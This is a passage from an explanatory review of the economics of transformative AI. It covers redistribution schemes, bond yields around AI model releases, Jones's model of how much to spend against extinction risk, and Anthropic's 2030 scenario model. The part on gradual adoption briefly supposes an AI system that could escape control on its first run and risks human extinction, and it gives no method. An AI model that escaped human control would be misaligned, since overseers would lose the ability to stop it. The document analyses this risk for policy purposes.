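The last row depends almost entirely on the growth rate. If labour's share fell to 22.9 percent, the transfer would be 22 percent of GDP with 5 percent growth and 37 percent with 2 percent growth. Tabarrok accepts that a collapsing labour share with ordinary growth would make redistribution very difficult. Bottlenecks could produce that combination.

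The arithmetic is correct, but the total does not show how the gains are distributed or what happens before the end of the ten years. Workers receive none of the extra output. Their income is the same as it would have been without AI, while capital income is 84 percent higher. The labour share might also fall before growth has had time to compensate. If it reached 45 percent after three years, total labour income would be 18 percent below its path without AI.

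Total pay can stay constant even when some workers suffer very large losses. Suppose office workers and manual workers each start with half of all pay. If office workers' pay halves and manual workers' pay rises by half, the total does not change. Tabarrok's *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026) discusses an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which total labour income holds steady, but restoring the pay of cognitive occupations would take about 9 percent of GDP.

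Tabarrok thinks this makes the problem look too hard. Over ten years, many accountants will retire, and young people will train as nurses instead. Governments can also help workers by replacing taxes on labour with taxes on consumption. At a labour share of 45 percent, he estimates that each dollar of tax shifted this way saves workers 55 cents, because capital owners pay that much of the new tax. This assumes that workers' share of spending equals their share of income. Capital owners tend to save more of their income, so workers might do 60 percent of the spending, which would reduce their gain to 40 cents. Unemployed people, who pay little tax on wages, would gain nothing from the cut.

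Tabarrok's precedents are American unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain's compensation of slave owners, which cost roughly 5 percent of GDP. They show that governments can raise such sums quickly. But these were an emergency programme and a one-off settlement, whereas a permanent fall in pay would require payments every year.

### Who should receive the money, and how

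In Jackson and Kanik's model, AI lowers the pay of the workers it replaces and raises the pay of the engineers who build it, and the government taxes the engineers to help the others. If the government only wants to keep displaced workers' consumption at its old level, the tax rate first rises and then falls, because a smaller share of the engineers' growing pay eventually covers the cost. If it wants everyone to share equally in the gains, the rate has to keep rising as AI improves. When one company has a monopoly on AI, a tax on its profits raises too little at first but enough later. The early years are therefore the hardest to finance, even though the model assumes that taxing wages does not discourage work.

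Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect computers and robots to become the scarce input once AI can do all essential work, so that the owners of this hardware receive nearly all income. Only policies that spread ownership of capital, or tax its returns and share the proceeds, would then permanently reduce inequality. They also note that inequality within a country is the same whether the profits go to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems. Their framework leaves out how people respond to taxes, so it can show which policies would redistribute this income, but not how much each would slow growth.

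The simplest way to share the proceeds is a universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone. Dynan and colleagues calculate that $15,000 a year for each American would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. That is very expensive today but would be far more affordable in an economy several times as large.

People may want work as well as money. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 67 percent thought a future without traditional jobs would be mostly bad, and 39 percent preferred guaranteed public jobs, compared with 31 percent who preferred a universal payment. Weinzierl would rather subsidise work, including meaningful work that now pays little. Korinek and Lockwood reply that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as structure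 in their lives, or benefits for others, such as political stability.

Payments to everyone also do little for someone who has just lost a well-paid job. Wage insurance is better suited to helping them. Under a now-lapsed American programme, workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade could receive half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. Someone who went from $40,000 to $32,000 would get $4,000 a year. Extending the programme to AI would mean deciding which job losses AI had caused, so Dynan and colleagues suggest that governments might base eligibility on broader signs, such as mass layoffs or shrinking occupations.

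*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) compares eleven policies by their effects on people's welfare and agency, including their democratic power, and by how feasible they are and how well they would hold up across scenarios. Including agency is useful because two policies that pay people the same amount can leave them with very different amounts of power. For example, a new government could cancel a monthly payment more easily than it could take away shares that people own.

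Both authors work for Google DeepMind, Imas as its director of AGI economics. Their employer would pay many of the taxes they discuss, and a compute tax would affect it very differently from a general consumption tax. That is no reason to dismiss the comparison, but its judgements of feasibility deserve particular scrutiny.

Another paper called *Economic Policy for AGI*, from Google DeepMind, uses an automated system of several AI agents to assess 24 policies. It recommends starting with a negative income tax, under which people with low incomes receive money instead of paying tax. With a guarantee of $15,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50 percent, someone with no income gets $15,000, someone who earns $20,000 gets $5,000, and payments stop at $30,000. The paper calls its strategy one of "least regret". The programme would stay small if AI had little effect on wages, and would grow without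 a new law if wages collapsed. Its cost would then rise as revenue from wages fell, so it would have to rely on taxes on consumption or capital.

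## Interest rates, asset prices and spending on catastrophic risk

Financial markets can react to AI years before it changes people's incomes. The price of a 20-year bond depends on what investors expect over the next 20 years, so economists have searched bond and share prices for signs that investors expect transformative AI. How people weigh consumption now against consumption later affects both interest rates and how much a society should spend to prevent an AI catastrophe.

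### Why a boom and a catastrophe both raise interest rates

The real interest rate is the return on a loan after inflation. In the simplest theory it is

r = ρ + δ + g/σ

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is their chance of dying each year and g is the growth they expect in their consumption. The last symbol, σ, is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, the same willingness to shift consumption between years that appeared as θ in the formula for taxing AI.

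People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save, and some would like to borrow. Lenders become scarce, so the interest rate rises. People who expect to die within ten years also have little reason to save. The table assumes that ρ is 1 percent and σ is 1, with continuous compounding.

| What people expect over the next ten years | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
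| Growth of 1% a year and no catastrophe | 2% |
| Growth of 30% a year, for certain | 31% |
| A 20% chance of 30% growth, otherwise 1% | 4.1% |
| Growth of 1% and a 20% chance of extinction by the end of the decade | 4.2% |

The last two rates are nearly the same because an extra dollar is worth almost nothing to someone whose income has grown more than tenfold, and nothing to someone who has died. The table also shows that a moderate chance of transformative AI adds only about two percentage points. A 10 percent chance of extinction would add about one. For the ten-year rate to reach 10 percent, people would have to think extinction more likely than not.

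### Low rates as evidence about AI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this theory to infer what investors believe. They consider AI that raises world growth above 30 percent a year and AI that causes human extinction. Expecting either would raise long-term real interest rates. Because those rates are low, they conclude that investors do not expect transformative AI soon. If markets combine information well, this gives everyone else a reason to doubt that it will arrive soon.

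Their main evidence is that real rates are higher when forecasters expect faster growth. They measured real rates from inflation-linked bonds where these existed. Elsewhere they subtracted professional forecasts of inflation from ordinary bond yields, using surveys that covered 89 countries over 30 years. They also adjusted for the risk that a government would default. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, the real rate rose by 0.2 to 1 point, and by about half a point on average.

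The relationship runs in the direction the theory predicts, but changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in interest rates. The researchers also dropped cases in which the growth forecast moved by more than half a point between surveys, to keep out noisy data. Their average estimate implies that a jump from 1 to 30 percent growth would raise the rate by about 15 points, so this figure extrapolates far beyond any change in the sample.

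Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals for the effect of mortality. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, though nobody has observed how a market prices the prospect of everyone dying.

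At the end of 2022 the ten-year real rate was 1.6 percent in the United States and −0.2 percent in Britain. On a simple reading of the historical relationship between real rates and growth, these rates imply growth forecasts of 2.6 and 0.7 percent a year, which are incompatible with explosive growth within the decade. But the American rate could have included a 10 percent chance of transformative AI if it would have been about 0.5 percent without that chance, which is not far-fetched given the British rate. Real rates are therefore strong evidence against investors having been nearly certain of transformative AI, but much weaker evidence against their having given it a 10 percent chance.

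### Who sets the rate

The argument holds only if some well-informed investors have enough money to move the bond market. In a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March 2026, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. Silicon Valley may be wrong, or the pension funds and central banks that hold most long-term bonds may not have thought much about AI. In the second case, low rates reflect the bondholders' beliefs and are little evidence about AI itself.

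Informed investors must also be able to profit from their belief. The natural trade is to sell long-term bonds short, which means borrowing bonds, selling them and buying them back later, ideally at a lower price. If the 20-year real rate rose from 2 to 4 percent, a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years would lose about a third of its value. But the short seller profits only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. An investor who expects extinction in 2040 gains nothing unless bond prices fall before then. Households would find it even harder to act on their belief, because no bank will lend against a salary increase that the borrower merely expects AI to bring.

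The weakest premise seems to be that bond buyers expect to share in the growth. In the equation, g is the growth of *their* consumption. If AI makes its owners rich while bond buyers expect their consumption to shrink by 1 percent a year, the rate in the example falls from 2 percent to zero. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) cites a model of this kind by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In it, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds, rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent.

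Chow and colleagues discuss some other exceptions. If people care only about their income relative to their neighbours', growth that raises everyone's income equally gives them no reason to save less. If AI keeps inventing new things people want to buy, an extra dollar might remain valuable even to the very rich. In both cases the prospect of extinction would still raise the interest rate. Uncertainty can lower it, because people who fear losing their income save more.

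### Bond yields when AI companies release models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, measured US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The measurements covered the 30 trading days before and after each date. If investors expected models to bring broadly shared growth, yields should have risen after impressive releases.

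Bond yields fell around the release of new AI models. The average decline was more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, which is large for a market that usually moves by a few hundredths of a point in a day. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers often receive models early, and lasted about six weeks.

Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the result with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that chance alone would produce declines this unusual about 4 percent of the time for windows of 15 trading days either side of the dates, and 13 percent of the time for the longer windows. A second test with different assumptions gave weaker evidence, at 8 and 15 percent.

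The pattern is clearer when the releases are split by how forecasts changed around them. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the expected arrival date of general AI moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the first group, and in the shorter windows a decline that large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The decline remained after controlling for economic news and after removing any single release. But more than half of the releases were in 2025, so the windows overlap heavily and the study has fewer than 30 independent observations.

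In the standard theory, falling yields mean investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome is less likely. The implied changes in these beliefs are implausibly large. Each release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, or 1.5 points across all 30 releases. Alternatively, the releases would together have lowered investors' estimate of the annual chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 2.9 percentage points, which is possible only if that estimate started at 2.9 percent or more. Andrews and Farboodi also argue that changes in this estimate cannot fully explain the fall in yields. Extinction would make inflation-linked and ordinary government bonds equally worthless, so a change in its perceived likelihood should not affect the ratio of their prices, but the ratio moved.

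They therefore consider explanations in which good news about AI can lower yields:

- **Unequal gains.** Bond buyers expect to lose out, as in Maresca's model.
- **More saving by the rich.** AI enriches people who save much of their income, and they put some of it into bonds. Ricardo Caballero of MIT has proposed a model of this kind.
- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make the American government more likely to repay what it owes.

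*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, argues for the last explanation. This explanation is the easiest to check, because investors can buy insurance against an American default. The price of that insurance showed no strong pattern around the releases, which counts against the explanation. Andrews and Farboodi also report a finding that fits the first explanation. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, though other readings are possible.

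If good news about AI does lower yields, low yields cannot show that investors dismiss AI. Low yields still make it unlikely that investors expect rapid growth whose gains most people will share.

### AI shares as insurance against lost wages

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that shares would be worthless after extinction, that a government might seize the profits of a transformative AI company, and that the company might not be listed on a stock exchange. Growth also raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits. If dividends grow as fast as consumption forever, then

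share price / yearly dividend = 1 / (ρ + (1/σ − 1) × g)

With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 0.5, raising growth from 1 to 5 percent lowers this ratio from 50 to about 17. With σ at 1 the ratio does not change, and with σ above 1 it rises. Economists disagree about whether σ is above or below 1.

In the study of model releases, neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved much. Yet AI shares had become very expensive by July 2026, when Chen (2026) called their valuations "extraordinary" in *Hedging the Singularity* and noted that prices across the S&P 500 were historically high relative to dividends. Expensive AI shares and low interest rates look contradictory if both reflect expected growth, but they are easier to reconcile if people buy AI shares to hedge against the AI outcomes they fear.

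Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, outlined the paper, and AI agents wrote all of it except the preface. In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total output by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by 25 percent while dividends on AI shares more than triple. The household is averse to risk, and an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to it after the leap as before. It will therefore pay a high price for shares that do well in that event. If the leap has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the ratio of price to dividends is roughly twice as high for AI shares as for other shares.

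A surveyor who earns about $60,000 a year could buy AI shares as insurance against AI halving that wage. Replacing the lost $30,000 by drawing 4 percent a year from savings would take $750,000. If AI shares rose fivefold as the wage fell, $150,000 of shares bought beforehand would be enough. But few surveyors have $150,000 to spare, and one who did would lose $75,000 if AI disappointed and the shares fell by half. The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar point in *robots took most jobs insurance* on Overcoming Bias. He argues that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages, so they need to arrange insurance before the danger becomes obvious.

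Listed shares would also be incomplete insurance. In Chen's model, much of the gain goes to founders and private investors, whose stakes the public cannot buy, or to companies that do not exist yet. Strong competition between AI companies could have a similar effect by passing the gains to customers. Chen also argues that households without insurance might want to block AI even when a good outcome is more likely than a bad one, but warns in the preface that this result is wrong as written and holds only if the model leaves out extinction.

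### What a 1 percent risk of death is worth

The possibility of extinction gives people a reason to save less, but also a reason to spend money on making extinction less likely. Economists use the value of a statistical life to put a dollar value on reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from some hazard, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure describes how people trade money against small risks, and is not a sum for which anyone would accept certain death.

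Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies the same method to AI. American government agencies use values of about $10 million or more. The amount a person would pay to avoid a 1 percent risk of death is then

1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000

American GDP per person is about $85,000 a year, so $100,000 is more than a year's income. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP per person. It would be worth paying at most that much to remove the whole risk, and at most a tenth as much to remove a tenth of it.

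Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent in the United States and led people to give up nearly 4 percent of GDP. The comparison shows that societies will bear large costs to avoid a small risk of death, though Jones acknowledges it doesn't show that they chose the right amount.

The full model has to specify how effectively spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The model assumes that people care only about their own lives. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for the decade.

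| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| People also value future generations | 29.5% |

The last two figures come from *preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter's summary of the study. Jones also repeated the calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. The average spending justified was above 8 percent of GDP, and most combinations justified at least 1 percent. The exceptions combined a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it.

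These results seem too high given the model's own numbers. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person at today's incomes. Safety spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, which is worth only $50,000 per person at $10 million a life. The discrepancy appears to come from the units, since the model measures spending as a share of a decade's income but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. When both use the same unit, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline returns about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero.

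| Chance of extinction | Best spending with matching units |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 1%, with money three times as effective | About 1% of GDP |
| 5% | 8.3% of GDP |
| 10% | 15.8% of GDP |

Large spending is therefore still justified if the danger is great enough. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At those levels of risk, large spending is justified even for people who care only about themselves. At 1 percent, it depends on how much each dollar spent reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

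### Growth against the risk of extinction

In his study of safety spending, Jones assumes that somebody will build the AI. In his earlier 2024 model, he considers whether it is worth building at all. AI in the model raises growth to 10 percent a year but first brings a one-time risk of killing everyone, and Jones asks how large a risk people should accept.

A simplified calculation shows what the answer depends on. Take a person with 40 years left to live, who values a year of life at 4.5 times a year's consumption (which gives roughly $10 million in total). Ignore impatience. The person should accept the AI if the risk is below

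1 − (value of life without AI / value of life with AI)

| What AI offers | Highest acceptable risk, σ = 1 | Highest acceptable risk, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth instead of none | 31% | 14% |
| 10% growth instead of 2% | 25% | 8% |
| 10% growth instead of 2%, and 40 more years of life | 71% | 55% |

When σ is 0.5, the value of extra consumption falls quickly, so even enormous wealth cannot justify much risk. But each extra year of life is worth nearly as much as the last, which is why Jones found that people might rationally accept quite large risks if AI also cured diseases. The second row shows the effect of an extension in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a summary of the model for non-economists. In this extension, the economy can grow without AI, and the case for taking high risks is weaker.

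The calculation treats AI adoption as a single choice between now and never. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) instead study a technology that society can adopt bit by bit, and whose dangers become clearer with time. As Chow and colleagues summarise the result, adoption should be gradual if it is irreversible.

Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and is worth 100 if it is safe and -300 if it is not. Adopting it everywhere at once is worth 20 on average. Society could instead try it in a tenth of the economy for a year and extend it only if it proves safe, losing a tenth of the remaining gains through the delay. The trial is worth 2 on average and the later adoption about 65, for a total of about 67. Going slowly is worth more than three times as much because society avoids most of the damage if AI is unsafe.

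Acemoglu and Lensman had disasters short of extinction in mind, and their argument depends on a small trial doing only a small amount of harm. If a dangerous AI could do the full damage of 300 during the trial, the gradual plan would be worth only 13, less than adopting everything at once. Gradual adoption therefore makes sense for AI in hospitals or banks, where an early failure does limited harm and people can learn from it. It is less helpful against a system that could escape control the first time anyone runs it, unless researchers can find the danger by other means. Jones's model doesn't include this kind of learning, because the risk in it is known from the start.

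Other economists have questioned whether slower growth is safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to be in danger but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth might then shorten the dangerous period. Their argument requires that a richer society would spend more on safety. This is plausible for a single government but less plausible for rival countries that each hope another will pay.

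### Objections to pricing extinction

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks to individuals, and the estimate does not extend to large risks. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death cannot pay $5 million to avoid a 50 percent chance. Jones's model allows for this by making each dollar more valuable as people give up more consumption. But the model starts from an American figure. People in poorer countries can pay much less for safety, so a calculation based on what they would pay would give a lower dollar value for preventing the same extinction.

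Extinction also prevents every future life, and counting those lives can dominate the calculation. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this reasoning would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government could not ask of its voters. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more to prevent catastrophes than governments now do. That is a more practical basis for policy, though people who care about distant generations will think it leaves out most of what is at stake.

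A related complaint is that these models count only consumption and survival. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, would add health, relationships, meaning and people's control over their own lives. These additions matter most for outcomes between the extremes. A future in which everyone is alive and rich but has no say in how AI systems run the world would count as a complete success in Jones's growth model.

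The models also describe one representative person who receives the average gain and bears the average risk. But the risk of extinction would fall on everyone equally, while the gains from faster growth would go disproportionately to people who own capital. A shareholder in an AI company and a translator who has lost work to AI could agree on the chance of extinction and the value of a life, yet reasonably disagree about whether to go ahead with developing AI.

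## Models that combine several specialisms

In the simplest theory, interest rates rise when people expect a boom. But Caselli and Manning's proof that better machines raise the average wage assumes a constant interest rate. Anyone who combines a growth forecast from one field with a wage forecast from another may therefore be describing an economy that could not exist. This mistake is easy to make because many forecasts cover only one or two outcomes. For example, the forecast of 30 percent growth in Cunningham's compendium has no entry for wages or unemployment.

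Integrated models avoid this problem by solving one set of equations for growth, wages, capital and employment together. This keeps the results consistent, partly because output per worker and the labour share together determine the average wage. If output per worker rises by a third and labour's share falls by a quarter, the average wage stays the same, even if a separate study of wages predicts a change. The disadvantage is that one bad assumption can distort every result.

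### Five inputs to a scenario

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, works out what different expectations about AI would mean for the US economy by 2030. It compares three scenarios.

The model is task-based, but it also divides each task into instances, such as the review of one contract. A firm may use AI for some reviews and not for others. The model splits workers into two groups, and AI affects only the group in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which makes up 62.4 percent of workers. The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

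Five inputs define a scenario:

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

In mid-2026 the first input was about 14 percent, based on records of how people use Anthropic's model, Claude. The second was about 10 percent, based on a cautious reading of government surveys of firms. The values for 2030 are assumptions.

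The effect on TFP follows from Hulten's theorem, as in Acemoglu's estimate. In the substantial scenario it is

labour share × work affected × use × gain = 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3 percent. (The gain enters as a natural logarithm, and 0.45 is the logarithm of 1.57.) The exact solution is 0.029. The same multiplication gives 0.7 percent for the modest scenario, close to Acemoglu's figure for a decade, and 14 percent for the extreme one. No single factor differs by more than three times between these two scenarios, yet the products differ by a factor of 20.

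A given saving raises productivity equally whether it comes from automation or augmentation, so the formula leaves out the split between them. The split does affect who receives the gain.

### Capital, research and the search for work

GDP rises by more than TFP because firms respond to AI by adding capital. In the substantial scenario, TFP ends 3.1 percent above its path without AI, the capital stock 13.8 percent and GDP 8.3 percent. How the gain is split depends on the capital supply elasticity, the percentage by which the capital stock expands when the rental price of capital rises by 1 percent. Approximately,

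rise in wage = (work affected × use × gain) − ⅔ × rise in rental price

With an infinite elasticity, the rental price does not change and the wage rises by 5.5 percent, as Caselli and Manning's theorem implies. With the elasticity of 3 that Korinek and colleagues use, the rental price rises by 4.6 percent and the wage by only 1.9 percent, before accounting for unemployment.

Research adds very little to growth in this model. The economy spends a set share of GDP on research, so AI speeds it up only by making GDP larger. A 5 percent larger GDP raises TFP growth from 1.00 to at most 1.05 percent a year. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is 0.6 percent above its old path in 2030. New ideas don't improve AI in the model, so it can't produce explosive research-driven growth. Any speed-up from AI building better AI has to be included in the assumed inputs.

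The last block is a search-and-matching model. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs can look for work in either group, but in normal times a month of searching in the other group counts for only 17 percent of a month in their own. Korinek and colleagues derive this figure from how often American job-finders switch groups. They lower it to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, reasoning that switching gets harder when many people attempt it at once. Each year, cognitive wages close only half the gap to the level that would keep everyone employed, so firms lay off people they would have kept at lower pay.

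### Results for 2030

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
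| Wage in other occupations, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | 0 | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

Wages outside cognitive work rise because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If AI makes architectural design cheaper, for example, customers order more buildings, and the number of builders then limits how many can be built.

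Growth of 15 percent could not last in this model, because AI would run out of cognitive work to take over. Even if AI were infinitely productive in every cognitive task and capital were unlimited at the old rate of return, output per worker would rise only about sevenfold.

Total labour income barely changes in the extreme scenario because the fall in labour's share almost exactly offsets the rise in GDP. If GDP without AI were 100, workers would receive 60. With AI, GDP is 132.4 and workers receive 45.2 percent of it, which is again about 60. Owners of capital get all the extra output. The average wage still ends 9.7 percent higher, only because fewer workers share the same total pay.

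There is also a large shift in income between workers that the total doesn't show. Without AI, cognitive occupations would have earned 37.4 of the 60. Lower wages and fewer jobs reduce that by 31 percent, or 11.6, and other occupations gain about as much. Restoring cognitive pay would take a transfer of 11.6 out of a GDP of 132.4, or roughly 9 percent, which is about what Social Security and Medicare cost together. After this transfer, everyone else would still have about 50 percent more income than without AI, well above the "more than 20 percent" that Korinek and colleagues mention.

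Compensating individual people would cost less than that transfer, which compensates occupations. About 13 percent of the labour force leaves cognitive work, and by 2030 about 5 percent has found jobs in the other group, where pay has risen. Making up the losses of those who remain in cognitive jobs or become unemployed would take roughly 6 percent of GDP. This may be too low, because newcomers in the model earn the full wage of their new occupation. Studies find that displaced workers typically lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay, with the losses concentrated among those who change occupation.

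### Capital supply and slow wages

The capital supply elasticity decides whether the average worker gains at all. In the extreme scenario:

| Capital supply elasticity | GDP | Average wage | Annual return to capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +21.3% | −9.2% | 10.3% | 41.2% |
| 3 | +32.4% | +9.7% | 8.3% | 45.2% |
| 6 | +37.2% | +18.3% | 7.5% | 46.9% |
| Infinite | +43.3% | +30.1% | 6.5% | 49.1% |

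In the substantial scenario, an elasticity of 1 also leaves the average wage 1.6 percent below its path without AI. The wage would match that path at an elasticity of about 1.3, according to an approximate formula in the study.

An elasticity of 3 looks too high for so short a period. The model's capital stock is worth about three and a half years of GDP. In the extreme scenario, it grows by an additional 56 percent, or nearly two years of GDP, between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. Extra investment would have to average more than half of GDP a year. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would supply less capital than an elasticity of 3 implies. They chose 3 because much of the new capital is compute, which world markets finance and firms can build in a year or two. This is reasonable for the modest scenario, where the extra capital is worth about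 a month of GDP. In the extreme scenario, either growth would be slower or wages would be lower than in the main results.

Wage rigidity determines whether cognitive workers suffer through lower pay or through unemployment. The next table also uses the extreme scenario.

| Share of the wage gap left after a year | Cognitive wage | Other wage | Cognitive unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −42.2% | +70.1% | 2.6% |
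| 50% | −11.5% | +33.6% | 17.9% |
| 75% | −2.9% | +25.8% | 21.7% |
| 90% | +2.8% | +21.1% | 24.0% |

In the top row, almost everyone keeps a cognitive job and unemployment is below normal, but pay has fallen by two fifths. Low unemployment would therefore be poor evidence that AI had not harmed workers.

In the worst combination for workers, AI's abilities, use and productivity gains follow the substantial scenario rather than the extreme one, while automation, new tasks and job search follow the extreme scenario and the capital supply elasticity is 1. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, but restoring the income of cognitive occupations would take 84 percent of that gain.

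### What Americans expect, and what reviewers doubt

In August 2026 the researchers surveyed 10,980 American adults about the model's inputs. They asked when AI would match a professional at eight tasks, from writing business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and how much people would use it. They also asked about automation, time saved, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation. The median respondent expected AI to match a professional at six of the eight tasks by 2030 and a displaced worker to search for about eight months. Opinions varied widely. For example, 39 percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 percent said it never would.

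Korinek and colleagues then ran the model on each person's answers, including only the 3,259 people who gave usable answers to all five questions about 2030. The median outcome was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent above its path without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent. The respondents did not forecast these outcomes themselves.

The result depends heavily on the wording of the first question. The median cognitive worker expected AI to handle 71 percent of knowledge work when going by the list of tasks, but the median was 27 percent when cognitive workers were asked about their own working hours. With the other median answers unchanged, the TFP formula gives 4.6 percent for the higher figure and 1.8 percent for the lower. People may underestimate how exposed their own jobs are, or they may know about parts of the job that task lists leave out.

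Eighteen outside economists, among them Acemoglu, David Autor, Moll and Restrepo, commented on a draft. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, their comments led the team to let the return to capital rise and to let wages differ between the two groups. The page also lists criticisms that remain open:

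- The model does not follow individual workers, so it gives only a coarse picture of what losing a job costs.
- Occupations exposed to AI might grow instead of shrinking.
- The extreme scenario may be more of a thought experiment, while the modest one may understate what the data already show.
- The model leaves out the demand that building data centres creates.
- AI might accelerate technological progress by more than the model allows.

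The doubt about whether occupations would shrink comes partly from disagreement over the elasticity, which measures how strongly demand for cognitive work responds to its price. At an elasticity of 0.5, demand never rises enough to keep everyone employed as cognitive work gets cheaper. At an elasticity of 2, with the substantial scenario's other values, cognitive employment would grow if less than about 38 percent of AI use were automation. The survey's median answer was 47 percent, close enough to 38 that growth isn't far-fetched, although most estimates of the elasticity are well below 2.

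An AI company has an interest in how the public sees the economic effects of AI, and the authors used Claude as a research and writing assistant. They published the equations and values, so outsiders can check the calculations and change the assumptions, but outsiders can't as easily check whether the three scenarios cover the right range.

### GATE: investment that speeds up automation

In the Anthropic model, the speed of AI progress is an assumption. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduced a model of the world economy in which it depends on investment. The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, where "endogenous" means that the model determines the outcome itself. The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), describes a loop with three stages:

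1. Spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which counts both the amount of computing and the efficiency of the software.
2. Larger training runs let AI do more tasks. Between a lower and an upper threshold, each doubling of effective compute adds the same share of tasks. The remaining compute runs "digital workers" on the tasks AI can already do.
3. Digital workers, people and capital produce output, and part of that output pays for more compute.

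In GATE, a "social planner", an imaginary ruler who knows how AI will develop, decides how much to invest to maximise people's welfare over time. The model therefore needs no markets and has no wages, prices or interest rates. Displaced workers either move to other tasks at once or never work again.

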